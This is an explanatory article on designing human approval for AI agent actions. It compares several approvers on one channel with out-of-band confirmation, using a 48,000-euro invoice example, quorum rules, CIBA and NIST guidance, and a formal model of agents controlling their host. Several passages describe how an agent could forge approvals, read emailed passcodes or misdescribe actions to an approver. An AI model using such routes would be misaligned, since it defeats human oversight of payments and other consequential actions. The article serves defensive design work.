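# Human approval of AI agent actions: one channel with several operators, or a second authenticated channel

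## What an approval consists of, and two ways to strengthen it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions and carries them out through software tools. It may read and send email, edit files, run commands or move money. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many agent products stop before the consequential ones and wait for a person. An approval is that person's recorded yes to one proposed action, without which the action does not run. The practice is common: Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time. (Some products let another model answer in the person's place, which is a separate subject.)

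An organisation that does not want a large payment to depend on a single click can ask more people to approve it over the system they already use, or it can ask for approval over a second authenticated channel. Such a channel is a separate path that has its own proof of who is answering and does not run through the agent's session or its host, the machine on which the agent runs. The two measures are easy to confuse because both involve two of something, either people or channels.

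### One invoice, five steps

Suppose a company's accounts department lets an agent handle supplier invoices. An invoice for 48,000 euros arrives with an email announcing that the supplier has changed banks. Company rules require the financial controller to approve any payment of this size. Five things then happen: the agent proposes the payment, a screen displays the request, the controller answers, a service checks the answer, and the payment runs.

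The proposal is a tool call, a structured instruction with a payee, an account number, an amount and a reference. The agent usually adds a sentence or two of explanation. Only the tool call moves money, and nothing ensures that the explanation matches it.

If the agent writes the text on the screen, the controller may read "March invoice from our regular supplier, 48,000 euros", which is true but omits that the account is new. As Kodathala and colleagues put it, a person in this position approves a description rather than an action. The remedy is a trusted display, where software that the agent cannot alter draws the request from the real action. The new account number then appears whether or not the agent mentions it.

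The controller then answers, perhaps by pressing a button, typing "yes", entering a code or touching a fingerprint reader. The answer is useful only if nobody else could have given it. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat fails this test, because anyone who can post in that chat can type it. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by the product manager Vivek Vuppala, argues that if the agent can click its own approve button, the record of the click means nothing. Vuppala also distinguishes signing in from confirming. The controller's morning login establishes who is at the keyboard, but it isn't evidence that the controller agreed to this payment in the afternoon.

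Anything the agent can read, write or operate is agent-reachable, including mailboxes, open sessions and stored credentials. This can be more than the designers of a safeguard assumed. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital wallet for agents in which the owner sets a spending cap. Raising the cap requires a one-time passcode that the wallet company emails to the owner. Many owners also let the agent read their email. For them the passcode is agent-reachable, so a correct passcode doesn't show that a person entered it.

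The service, which in the example is the company's payment system, must check that the answer came from an operator (a person entitled to approve agent actions) and that it answers this particular request. It recognises operators through enrolment, an earlier step that registers a person's device or key as one that may approve. In their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder described a principle that applies here, complete mediation. The system must check every access to every object for authority, so it needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They also told designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. An approval that the agent can reuse for another invoice is such a remembered result.

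Finally the payment runs, and it should be the one the controller saw. Binding is a technical tie between an approval and one exact action, which makes the approval invalid for any other action. Vuppala's design has a simple version for requests to open a company dashboard. The service that makes the change reads the details from the stored approval record and ignores whatever the agent tells it at that moment.

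The channel consists of the display, the input that takes the answer, and the links between them and the checking service. It includes the display because a false display can do as much harm as a forged click. Breckenridge and colleagues model three parties: a human controller, a platform on which the agent runs, and a service that gates the action. The controller can reach the service only through the platform. If the agent controls the platform, the service receives a yes and cannot tell whether the controller or the agent produced it. They prove that in this arrangement no protocol can both accept an honest controller's approvals and reject every approval the controller did not give. The path has to end at something the agent cannot access or imitate, such as a separate trusted device. They acknowledge that complete control of the platform is a strong assumption, and many deployed agents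 run under restrictions that hold in practice. But if those restrictions fail and the agent gains control of the platform, the service can no longer rely on a click as evidence that the controller approved the action.

### What exactly there are two of

"Two approvals" is an ambiguous phrase, because people, accounts, devices and channels can each be multiplied without the others.

A checking service can distinguish only accounts, not the people using them. In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, the entity to which a system grants authority is a "principal", and several individuals may share one. Two clerks who share the login "finance" therefore count as one account, while a manager with an everyday login and an administrator login counts as two. Requiring approval from two accounts guarantees two approvers only if each person has one approving account that nobody else can use. An account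 is compromised when an outsider, the agent or anyone else besides its owner can use its credentials or live session.

Counting devices can be similarly misleading, because two devices can share one channel. Suppose the agent posts its requests in the company's chat workspace, and the controller has the workspace open on a laptop and a phone. The request appears on both screens, from the same server and under the same login, and the controller can answer it from either one.

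Adding the finance director as a second approver, with her own account and laptop but in the same workspace, still leaves one channel, because the same software shows the request to both people and carries both answers back. Anyone who can change what the workspace shows can change it for both the controller and the director. Engineers call this a common cause, a single failure that disables several safeguards counted as separate. Kodathala and colleagues make the same point about login security with the phrase "independence, not count". A password and a one-time code count as two factors, but a customer who types both into the same fraudulent web page gives both to the same thief.

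The number of operators and the number of channels matter most when designing approvals. They give four combinations, shown here for the invoice.

| | One channel | Two channels |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | The controller clicks "approve" in the chat workspace where the agent posted the request. | The request appears in the workspace, but the payment system accepts only a yes from the controller's enrolled phone, which it contacts directly. |
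| Two operators | The controller and the finance director both click "approve" in the same workspace. | The controller clicks in the workspace, and the director confirms on her enrolled phone. |

The phone in the right-hand column must use a communication path separate from the chat workspace. A phone that only runs the workspace's app belongs in the left-hand column.

Either measure strengthens the approval only if the extra yes is required. If the payment system accepts a yes from either the workspace or the phone, an attacker can choose the easier of the two, so adding the phone makes the company less secure. The same holds for people, which is why rules about several operators use a quorum (k-of-n), meaning that k different operators out of n must approve before the action runs. With two operators, requiring only one lets approvals continue while the other is on holiday, but requiring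 both is what adds protection.

The bottom right cell also covers two arrangements of the same people and equipment. In one, the controller approves in the workspace and the director approves on her phone, so someone who takes over the workspace can give the controller's approval and then needs only the director's. In the other, both approve on enrolled phones, so someone who takes over the workspace can give neither approval.

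### Two different failures

The 48,000 euros can go to the wrong place in two quite different ways.

In one case, someone other than the controller runs the path that carries the request and the reply. The request may never reach the controller, yet an approval comes back anyway, or the screen may show one account while the payment is addressed to another. Either way, the controller has not agreed to what happened and could honestly tell an investigator so.

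In the other, the path works correctly, but the controller approves something harmful. A fraudster wrote the email about the change of bank. The agent took it at face value and proposed the payment, and the screen displayed the new account number accurately. The controller was busy, or saw no reason to doubt the request, and approved it. Every technical check passes because the controller really did approve the payment.

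A second channel addresses the first of these situations. A phone outside the agent's reach can show the real account number and return an answer that the agent could not have made. It does little about the fraudulent email, because it shows the same accurate number to the same busy controller. A second operator addresses that problem, since the finance director may know the supplier, remember a similar trick, or ring the number on the old contract. But if she reads the request in the workspace that somebody else controls, her judgement is based on false information or is never used.

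This pairing oversimplifies slightly, because a second operator also stops a thief who has stolen only the controller's password, provided that the workspace itself is secure. A quorum therefore gives some protection against impostors, but none against someone who controls the part of the path that both operators share.

Breckenridge and colleagues consider a case between bad judgment and a takeover of the path, in which people hand their approvals over to the agent out of laziness or so they can blame it later. A controller who gives the agent the passcode "to save time" has not judged the payment at all, and in the payment system the result looks just like a takeover. A second channel helps only if the controller cannot hand that over too. Breckenridge and colleagues call a protocol "strong" only if it holds up against such a person.

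Recent technical work on agent approvals deals mostly with control of the path. Breckenridge and colleagues leave out of scope whether people engage with requests or rubber-stamp them. Kodathala and colleagues call independence from the agent necessary but insufficient, because a person can still approve a harmful action that the screen shows accurately, and they report no data from human subjects. These proofs and measurements can therefore support claims about a second channel, but evidence on whether a second operator catches the fraudulent invoice has to come from studies of people.

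### Where the two ideas come from

Both measures derive from "separation of privilege", one of eight principles for designing secure systems listed by Saltzer and Schroeder, who credited R. Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973. They wrote that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one, because the owner can keep the keys apart and make different programs, organisations or individuals responsible for them. After that, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. The principle doesn't favour more people over more channels, since giving the keys to two individuals adds a second operator and putting them in two separate programs comes closer to adding a second channel. In either case, the keys must actually be kept apart. Another of the eight principles, "least common mechanism",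 is to limit machinery that all users share and depend on, and the chat workspace fits that description fairly well.

Their own examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons. The famous one is the nuclear version, known as the two-man rule. According to a US Air Force passage quoted in President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, it is meant to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". Missile silos enforce the rule with two keys placed too far apart for one person to turn both within the short time allowed.

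Finance used two-person control earlier. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories, traces the practice to at least 1855, when a British railway company carried gold in safes with two locks that took different keys. A thief with accomplices on the railway's staff obtained copies of both keys and took gold from the safes on the way to the coast. Officials in Boulogne discovered the theft when they weighed the boxes and found one about forty pounds lighter than it had been in London. In 1904 a committee of American bankers recommended that two people be present whenever a vault opened or closed, and complained of attendants who handled both keys to a customer's box while the customer was out of sight. By 1914 one safe-deposit company had told a court that its boxes opened only with two keys or two combinations, one held by the customer and one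 by the company. Banks now call the general practice segregation of duties.

Asking for approval over a second channel is a newer practice, and it spread in online banking as a response to infected computers. *Out-of-band puts fraud out of bounds*, an article in the trade magazine Banking Exchange, describes a bank that was giving customers security tokens that generate one-time passwords. Someone hijacked one of the passwords and nearly completed a fraudulent transfer before the bank's monitoring caught it. The bank stopped the rollout and switched to confirming transactions over a different channel from the one customers use to start them.

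US bank regulators defined out-of-band authentication in 2011 in the *Supplement to Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment*, joint guidance issued through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). Under their definition, a transaction begun over one delivery channel, such as the internet, must be verified over an independent one, such as the telephone, before it goes through. They said the method was popular because customers' computers were increasingly vulnerable to malware. They also warned that it may not work if the confirmation goes to, or comes from, the device that started the transaction, since an attacker may already control that device.

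The 2011 text lists "dual customer authorization through different access devices" and out-of-band verification as separate controls. It notes that a business may combine them by having someone other than the initiator give the out-of-band confirmation, which corresponds to the bottom right cell of the table. FFIEC's *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems* replaced the document in 2021 and still treats approval by more than one employee and out-of-band communication as separate. Agent developers have since borrowed the banking idea. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends an existing out-of-band protocol that lets an agent ask for a user's authorisation and continue other work while it waits.

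## Several operators on one channel

Accounts departments usually involve a second person in a payment through a procedure called maker-checker, in which one employee enters the payment and another releases it. For the 48,000-euro invoice, a clerk enters the payee, the bank account number and the amount. The payment system stores the payment without sending money. The controller then opens the list of waiting payments, compares this one with the invoice, and releases or rejects it. Because the system recorded which user account entered the payment, it can refuse a release from that account.

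This works only if the software treats entering and releasing as two operations, so that a rule can give them to different people. Vogt, in *Multiple Authorization*, pointed out that many systems don't separate them. A file system has a command for reading a file but usually none for approving someone else's attempt to read it. Vogt proposed giving each person a fraction of the right to carry out an operation, such as a half or a third, and suspending any attempt until other people's fractions bring the total to at least one. Those people can inspect all the details of the suspended operation, and a rejection stops it.

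Vogt preferred approving a colleague's waiting operation to lending the colleague credentials in advance. A lender loses control of the credentials and has to foresee every use of them, whereas an approver decides on the actual amount and account. Agent products that pause a tool call for approval work in much the same way.

### Who the maker is when an agent enters the payment

If the agent counts as the maker of a payment, anyone may release it, including the clerk who told the agent to make it. If the clerk does, only one person is involved in a payment that used to involve two. If the clerk counts as the maker, somebody else has to release it.

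Netresearch's *ADR-172* (2026), a decision record for agent software that works with the website management system TYPO3, addresses whether the person who starts an agent's run may also approve its actions. The software used to allow this, which Netresearch noticed during a demonstration in which the pause itself worked as intended. Netresearch added a setting to each agent configuration, off by default, that makes the software refuse approval from the user who started the run. The run then keeps waiting so that a colleague can decide.

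The person who started the run may still deny the pending action, because a denial never executes it. Administrators can't approve their own requests either, since permission to act on every run doesn't make them a second reviewer. Netresearch decided against a single setting for the whole installation because an agent that can write to pages carries a different risk from one that only reads. If an organisation turns the switch on without giving a second person the right to approve, its runs will get stuck.

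The switch compares accounts, which leaves two gaps. If two colleagues share a login, the software blocks both from approving a run that either of them started, which is inconvenient but safe. The second gap matters more for agents. A run that starts under a service account (a login for a program) has no human initiator to exclude, and Netresearch leaves such runs to a separate permission system. If an agent processes new invoices every night under a service account, one operator's approval is enough to release a payment, even with "four-eyes" approval switched on. A company that wants two people to review those payments needs a rule that counts approvers.

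### Counting to k

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) sets out such a rule in detail. Each operator signs the exact action with a key on their own device. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols. It is not a standard, and it expires in March 2027. Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, develops the system the draft describes.

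Suppose the company lists the controller, the finance director and the treasurer, and requires signatures from two of them. The list pairs each person with a role. A genuine signature from an enrolled employee who isn't on the list for this payment doesn't count. The payment service must get the list from a source it already trusts, because whoever delivers the signatures could supply a more lenient list.

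Every approver must be someone other than the initiator. The approvers must also differ from one another, which the service checks by both name and key. The key check catches one device enrolled under two names, but not one person who has enrolled two devices under two names. Schrock leaves that problem to enrolment, when somebody has to verify who holds each device.

Each operator can refuse, and a refusal is a signed record that can never become an approval. In Schrock's scheme, one refusal doesn't automatically block the action. If the treasurer refuses and the other two operators approve, their two approvals still meet the quorum, and the service has to decide how much weight to give the refusal. In Vogt's scheme, any rejection blocks the operation. A company should decide in advance how to treat a refusal, because the person who refused may be the only one who rang the supplier.

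Approvals also expire. By default, every signature must come within 900 seconds of the earliest one. This limits how long an attacker has to target another operator after finding one approval already in place. The times come from the signed records, which can be backdated, so the service also needs its own clock. If the list is malformed or a signature is missing, the service refuses to pay. The software that collects the approvals has already made most of the checks, but it might be untrustworthy, so the service runs all of them itself just before the payment.

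"K-of-n" can also mean a way of storing a secret so that any k of n fragments can rebuild it. Schrock warns against confusing the two meanings. A rebuilt secret shows that someone combined enough fragments, not that different people looked at a payment.

Choosing k and n involves a trade-off. Any k operators can together approve a payment, but n − k + 1 absences are enough to prevent one.

| Rule | Operators needed to approve a bad payment | Groups of that size an attacker can choose from | Absences that stop all payments |
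|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 of 10 | 2 | 45 | 9 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 |

Adding operators to the list can reduce delays from holidays and slow replies, but it also makes approvals easier to abuse if the number required (k) stays at two. With a list of ten, a dishonest operator has nine possible accomplices, and an outsider has ten accounts to try.

### In parallel or in order

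Under a parallel rule, any k people on the list may answer, in any order. Under an ordered rule, each place on the list belongs to a particular person in a particular role, and they answer in turn. Schrock's example lists a programme officer, then an authorising official, then an inspector general. If an ordered rule requires two of these three, the programme officer and the authorising official must both answer, and the inspector general can't stand in for either.

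Order is useful when the roles check different things. The controller might confirm that the company owes the money before the treasurer confirms where it should go. Schrock recommends that, for high-value actions, later operators see what earlier ones decided. The price is that one absent person can hold up everyone after them. (Whether an operator who has seen a colleague's yes still judges independently is a question about people.)

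It is surprisingly hard to prove that operators really answered in turn. Earlier versions of the draft linked each approval to information that existed before anyone had signed, so the link was no evidence of order. Schrock's September 2026 version links each approval to the finished one before it:

link(S) = SHA-256(label, zero byte, S)

Here S is the previous operator's complete approval, including the signature, written in a fixed format. The label identifies this version of the scheme, and SHA-256 reduces any data to a short fingerprint. The next operator signs a text that contains this fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly compute the fingerprint of a signature that doesn't exist yet, so the treasurer must have signed after the controller. The fingerprint doesn't prove that the treasurer read the controller's approval, or that either of them signed at the stated time. Schrock claims no formal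 proof for the new link. Three verification programs, in different programming languages, must agree on a shared set of test cases, but they come from one team, and Schrock calls their agreement a consistency check.

### Rules that require two people

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a catalogue of safeguards that organisations often use when they need a formal basis for such a policy. Its control AC-3(2), "dual authorization", requires two authorised individuals to approve whichever privileged commands or other actions the organisation specifies. NIST says this reduces the risk from insiders. It suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion, and asks organisations to consider the danger of waiting for a second approval when public safety or the environment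 needs an immediate response.

A neighbouring control, AC-5, covers jobs rather than single actions. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces the control, which requires an organisation to identify and document the duties it wants to keep apart, then define access rights that support the separation. Under the control's discussion, also found in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, staff who administer access control should not, for example, also administer audit functions. For agent approvals, the employee who can add names to the list of operators should not also control the log that would reveal a false name. According to the discussion, violations can also span several systems. For example, a clerk with no approval rights in the payment system may be able to reset the finance director's password in another.

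Two people clicking "approve" in the same chat workspace can satisfy AC-3(2), because the control requires two individuals but does not specify what they must look at or which devices they must use.

The EU's AI Act has a two-person rule with a much narrower scope. Article 14(5), as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, bars an organisation from acting on an identification made by a remote biometric identification system until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. These people must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

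Remote identification means identifying people without their active involvement. The European Commission gives the example of comparing stadium camera footage with a database after an incident to find the offenders. Unlocking a phone with one's face or confirming one's identity to a bank doesn't count. Article 14(5) therefore doesn't cover a controller who approves an agent's payment with a face scan, and it covers almost none of the agent actions discussed here.

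The rule is also looser than maker-checker. It requires separate judgements from two people but doesn't require separate screens. According to *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, one of the two may be the person operating the system, and it could be enough for the system's logs to record the separate verifications automatically.

The rule isn't in force yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for this class of high-risk system, following amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

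### When every operator reads the same false screen

A quorum guards against one dishonest operator as well as one who is mistaken or impersonated. Schrock is frank about its limits: it doesn't stop the required number of operators from conspiring, or one person from coercing all of them. It does leave signed evidence of who approved. (An attacker who steals operators' accounts raises further problems.)

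The protection also depends on the operators seeing the real action. Schrock warns that the software collecting the approvals could show different people different versions of a request while every signature stayed valid. Operators could discover this by comparing what they were shown, but not if the software showed all of them the same false version.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that one operator overlooks a bad payment on an accurate screen, and q the chance that an attacker controls the screen they all share. Assume that the operators judge independently and that a false screen deceives everyone. The chance that k required operators all approve the bad payment is then

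q + (1 − q) × pᵏ

If p is 10% and q is 1%, both invented values, one operator approves the bad payment about 10.9% of the time, two operators about 2%, and three about 1.1%. Adding a fourth and a fifth operator barely changes the result, which can never fall below 1%. After the second or third operator, the company would do better to work on the screen than to add more people.

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about 1.5 billion dollars in this way on 21 February 2025. It kept the funds in a wallet that required signatures from several people, each with a separate key, to release them. The signers believed they were approving a transfer between two of the exchange's own wallets. Bybit said the signing interface had displayed the correct address while the underlying transaction did something else. Investigators working for Bybit traced the false display to the systems of Safe, which supplied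 the wallet software, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

Bybit was moving its own funds, not supervising an agent, but its signers were in the same position as two operators in one chat workspace. Enough authorised people signed, as the quorum required, but they had no trusted display. More signers using the same interface would have seen the same address. The remedy is to let signers read the transaction in software that does not depend on the shared interface, and to have them refuse to sign anything they cannot read there.

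### Google's comparison of a second person with a second device

Google's engineers had described a similar weakness in their own approvals. In *Design for Least Privilege*, chapter 5 of *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues discuss how to control risky changes to the computers that run Google's services. They call approval by another person "multi-party authorization" and value it because it prevents mistakes, deters dishonest employees with the risk of discipline, and forces an attacker to compromise another person or devise a change that passes a colleague's review. It also leaves a record for later investigations.

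They prefer approvals for narrow operations to approvals for broad access. A colleague who approves one specific configuration change knows fairly precisely what will happen, whereas approving an hour of administrator rights means agreeing to whatever the administrator does in that hour.

Google's engineers say that an approver may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of all approvals. They write that the system "is of little value" if people can't say no. A controller may likewise feel unable to reject a request that their finance director has already approved.

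The technical weakness they identify is that approvers in a large organisation tend to use the same centrally managed workstations. The more alike these machines are, the more likely an attacker who can take over one can take over several or all of them, in which case requiring a second approver adds little protection. The classic solution is to give each person a second, more tightly protected computer for sensitive work. In Google's experience, users end up wanting the same features on both machines, and the duplicate set is expensive and hard to sustain once management's attention has moved on.

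Their alternative, "three-factor authorization", relies mainly on a separate device, despite its name. An engineer starts a sensitive operation from a managed workstation. Before the operation runs, a separate service must supply a signed statement that it sent the request to the engineer's phone, that the phone displayed it, and that the engineer acknowledged it. The phone is hardened, with only certain apps allowed and extra monitoring of its network traffic. Barrett and colleagues find that people accept such restrictions more readily on a phone than on a computer.

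The request on the phone goes to the engineer who started the operation, so no second person is involved. According to Barrett and colleagues, multi-party authorization protects against an employee acting alone and against the compromise of an individual workstation, whereas three-factor authorization protects against a broad compromise of the workstations. When used alone, three-factor authorization "does not provide any protection against insider threats", since a dishonest engineer will confirm their own request.

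For the riskiest operations, they recommend combining the two, so that the engineer who starts the operation confirms it on the phone and a colleague approves it on an ordinary web page. They consider this a very strong defence against most combinations of these threats, at relatively little cost. An attacker who controls every workstation can imitate the colleague but can't answer on the phone, and a dishonest engineer still needs the colleague's approval. A dishonest engineer who also controls the colleague's workstation can still defeat the arrangement. An organisation that copies it for agents must also decide who should confirm by phone when the agent started the work by itself.

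## How a second channel works, and when it is separate

Google built its own service for sending requests to engineers' phones, but other companies can use a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), the out-of-band protocol that *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes standards for online login, finished CIBA in 2021. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) is meant for situations such as a bank teller checking a customer's identity or a shopper paying at a till. The customer may not control the device that needs the permission, so they answer on their own phone. An agent that works through invoices while the controller is elsewhere creates much the same situation. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API* includes a version of CIBA for financial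 services.

Some descriptions of CIBA give it the number RFC 9126, which belongs to a different standard. *OAuth 2.0 Pushed Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Campbell and colleagues), the actual RFC 9126, describes how a program can send the details of an access request straight to a login server and receive a reference to use in the next step.

### From the agent's request to the controller's phone

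To pay the 48,000-euro invoice, the agent's backend (the server software that runs the agent) requests permission from the company's login service. The login service sends the request to the controller's phone, which it has already enrolled. If the controller approves, the login service issues a token, a string of characters that grants a stated permission for a limited time. The payment system pays only when it receives this token.

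The backend sends its request directly to the login service, without going through anyone's browser. It proves its identity, states the permission it wants, and identifies the person who has to answer, for example by email address or phone number. It can also include a short message for that person. The login service checks the request and immediately returns a reference number too long to guess and the number of seconds until the request expires. Fernandez and colleagues use 120 seconds in their example.

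The login service then contacts the controller's phone. The controller proves who they are, perhaps with a fingerprint, reads the request, and approves or refuses it. The agent has no part in this exchange. If the controller approves, the login service issues the token, and the backend presents it to the payment system. If the controller refuses or doesn't respond in time, the backend gets an error and no token. The reference number stops working once the backend has exchanged it for a token.

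The backend can get the answer in three ways. In poll mode, it repeatedly queries the login service, by default no more than once every five seconds. In ping mode, the login service calls a web address that the company registered in advance, and the backend then collects the token. In push mode, the login service sends the token itself to that address. Push needs the most care because the backend doesn't have to prove its identity again before the token arrives, so if the wrong address were registered, the token would go to somebody else. Fernandez and colleagues therefore advise login services to check who controls the address. The controller sees and answers the request the same way in all three modes, so the choice of mode doesn't affect whether the agent can give the approval itself.

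### What CIBA leaves to the company

CIBA assumes that the login service has some way to reach the person out of band, but doesn't specify which. Auth0, which sells login software, offers CIBA for agents and by default sends a notification to its own app on an enrolled phone. Customers can also switch on email, in which case the person follows a link and approves in a browser. Auth0 recommends the app because email is more vulnerable to phishing.

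WSO2's *Access Control for Ambient Agents*, a tutorial from another vendor, uses email throughout. An agent watches the stock market for an investor called Alice, who must approve any trade above 1,000 dollars. A share price crashes at 3 a.m. and the agent makes a CIBA request. Alice clicks a link in an email, logging in first if she isn't logged in already. Suppose, though, that Alice's agent can also read her email and use her browser. Every CIBA message could then be in perfect order even though the approval came from the agent. The arrangement lacks a path outside the agent's reach, and the remedy is to send the request to an enrolled device. (The tutorial also sets requests to expire after 120 seconds, which seems optimistic for someone who is asleep.)

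The company also decides what the controller reads. CIBA has an optional "binding_message" field for a short code that appears on both devices, so the person can check that both are handling the same transaction. Despite its name, the field doesn't limit the approval to that transaction. WSO2 uses it for the agent's one-sentence description of the trade. Auth0 supports an extension that sends the payee and amount as structured data, so the controller sees "Approve payment of $50.00 to ExampleCorp" instead of a generic prompt. The agent's backend still supplies that data. The token can also permit more than the controller read about. In WSO2's example, it covers trading in general, not one purchase. Tying the approval to the exact action therefore takes further measures.

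CIBA's "user code" safeguard suits agents badly. To stop people from sending someone unwanted requests, a login service can require a secret code that the person gives the client each time and that the client must not store. This works at a bank counter, where the customer is there to give the code, but an agent that processes invoices at night has nobody to ask. If the agent kept a copy of the code, it could send unlimited requests. Limiting how many requests the login service sends to one phone is more practical.

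### NIST's test for a separate channel

A company that follows CIBA can still end up with one channel, so it needs another way to check whether it has two. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) provide a test for logins, much of which also applies to approvals. The person must have a physical device that communicates securely with the checking service over a channel separate from the one where the login began. Both channels may end on the same device, as long as the device doesn't leak information from one to the other without the person's participation.

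That last condition is easy to break. If the controller's text messages also appear on the laptop where the agent runs, codes sent to the phone reach the agent. The condition can also fail if the agent runs on the phone itself. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that phone agents commonly use accessibility services, which can read other apps' screens and tap on them.

NIST bans email for out-of-band authentication because a password alone may be enough to open a mailbox, and because attackers can intercept or reroute messages. This ban alone would rule out WSO2's email approvals. NIST still permits codes sent by text message or voice call but classes them as "restricted". A service that uses them has to offer alternatives and treat a change of phone number as a new enrolment, and it should watch for warning signs such as a recently changed SIM card. According to NIST's *Change Log*, the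 same revision dropped a ban on internet phone numbers. Texts to such a number may arrive in an app on a computer, so a company with agents should find out where the texts go before relying on the number.

The guidelines also rule out comparing a code on two screens and then pressing "approve" on the phone. NIST withdrew this option because people tend to approve without comparing, and because attackers had sent repeated requests until someone approved one to make them stop. Choosing the right code from a list isn't enough either, since people can guess. The person must transfer a code from one channel to the other, for instance by typing it or scanning a QR code. The code must have at least six digits, work only once and expire within ten minutes. A CIBA request that the controller approves with a plain tap doesn't meet these rules, although an app that signs with its own key may qualify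 as a different type of authenticator.

NIST allows the code to travel in either direction. Treating the directions as equal makes sense for a login, where the person is confirming their own session. For an agent's payment, the direction matters because one has to consider which messages the agent can read and which it can forge. If the controller reads a code on the phone and types it into a page on the agent's host, the agent can see a valid code, and an ordinary code doesn't specify a payee or an amount. If the code appears on the page and the controller types it into the phone, the answer reaches the checking service over the phone's own connection.

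### When every message passes through the agent's machine

Breckenridge and colleagues built a formal model around those two abilities. It includes the controller, the agent's machine, the payment system (the "service") and, optionally, a trusted device. One-way links connect them, and each link is labeled with what an attacker can do to the messages on it.

On an authentic link, an attacker can read every message but can't change or add any. On a confidential link, the attacker learns nothing about the messages but can add new ones. A secure link has both protections, and an insecure link has neither. The attacker can delay or destroy messages on any link, so even a secure link doesn't stop an agent from blocking approvals.

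Theorem 4 states that no protocol is safe without a trusted device, and the proof is short. Suppose that under some protocol, the payment system accepts a payment when an honest controller agrees to it. The protocol must then specify how the controller responds to each message. The agent can run a copy of those instructions, give it every message meant for the controller, and have it agree. The payment system then receives the same messages it would have received if the real controller had agreed, so it accepts the payment even though the real controller has seen nothing.

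Stronger cryptography doesn't help, and the proof would hold even if the controller could do cryptography in their head. It assumes that the controller and the payment system start without a shared secret, but a password would help only until the controller first typed it on that machine, where the agent could read it.

Breckenridge and colleagues find this weakness in several widely used products, including the approval prompts of LangGraph, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Claude Code. In these products, software on the agent's own host reports the person's approval.

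### What a trusted device has to add

Giving the controller a device isn't enough on its own. Theorem 7 gives the exact conditions under which a safe protocol exists:

- Between the device and the human, either the device can show something that the agent cannot read, or the human can give an answer that the agent cannot forge.
- Between the device and the service, either the device can send something that the agent cannot forge, or the service can send something that the agent cannot read.

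Both conditions must hold. If the condition for the human fails, the agent can read whatever the device shows and forge the controller's replies, so it can impersonate the controller. If the condition for the service fails, the agent can impersonate the device, and the payment system would enrol the agent's key without being able to detect the substitution.

Breckenridge and colleagues show that the conditions are sufficient by building protocols that need nothing more. The device creates a private key for making signatures and a matching public key that the payment system uses to check them. If the link from the device to the payment system is authentic, the device sends the public key over it. If the only protected link is a confidential one in the other direction, the payment system sends a secret over it, and the device signs its public key with that secret. The agent never sees the secret,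 so it can't enrol a key of its own in the same way.

Approval also has two versions. If the controller can give the device input that the agent can't forge, the controller enters the payment on the device, which signs it. If the device can show the controller something that the agent can't see, it displays the payment with a fresh code. The controller types both into the agent's machine, which passes them to the device, and the device signs only the payment for which it issued that code. It can therefore be safe to type a code into a computer that the agent controls, but only if the agent couldn't read the code beforehand and the code works for only one payment, neither of which is true of ordinary emailed codes.

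In both versions the signature goes back to the payment system through the agent's machine. The agent can withhold it but can't alter it without making it invalid. A second channel therefore doesn't need a separate connection all the way to the payment system, as long as the agent can't produce the controller's answer or the device's signature.

The model gives the agent full control of its machine but otherwise assumes favourable conditions. The payment system carries out exactly what the controller approved, nobody can forge a signature, and the controller actually reads the request. The model also includes only one human and one device, so the theorems don't settle how the payment system knows that an enrolled phone belongs to the controller and not to the clerk. The company has to establish that at enrolment. The theorems also don't cover harm from delivering only some of the genuine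 approvals. For example, an agent could deliver the approval of a payment and suppress the approval of its cancellation.

### Devices that lack one property

Breckenridge and colleagues then work out which real devices satisfy Theorem 7. A device's screen and buttons determine its links with the human, and its key determines its links with the service.

Besides a trusted display, the device needs a trusted input that software can't operate or imitate, such as a physical button or a fingerprint sensor wired to secure hardware. It also needs an attested key, which comes with a certificate, traceable to the manufacturer, showing that a genuine device created the key. The key must stay on the device, so that even the owner can't copy it.

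| Method | Trusted display | Trusted input | Attested key | Key can't leave | Safe if the agent controls the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code by email or text | No | No | No | No | No |
| Code from an authenticator app | No | No | No | No | No |
| FIDO2 security key | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| World app | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Push app (Duo) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ledger wallet, key from recovery seed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the human is honest |
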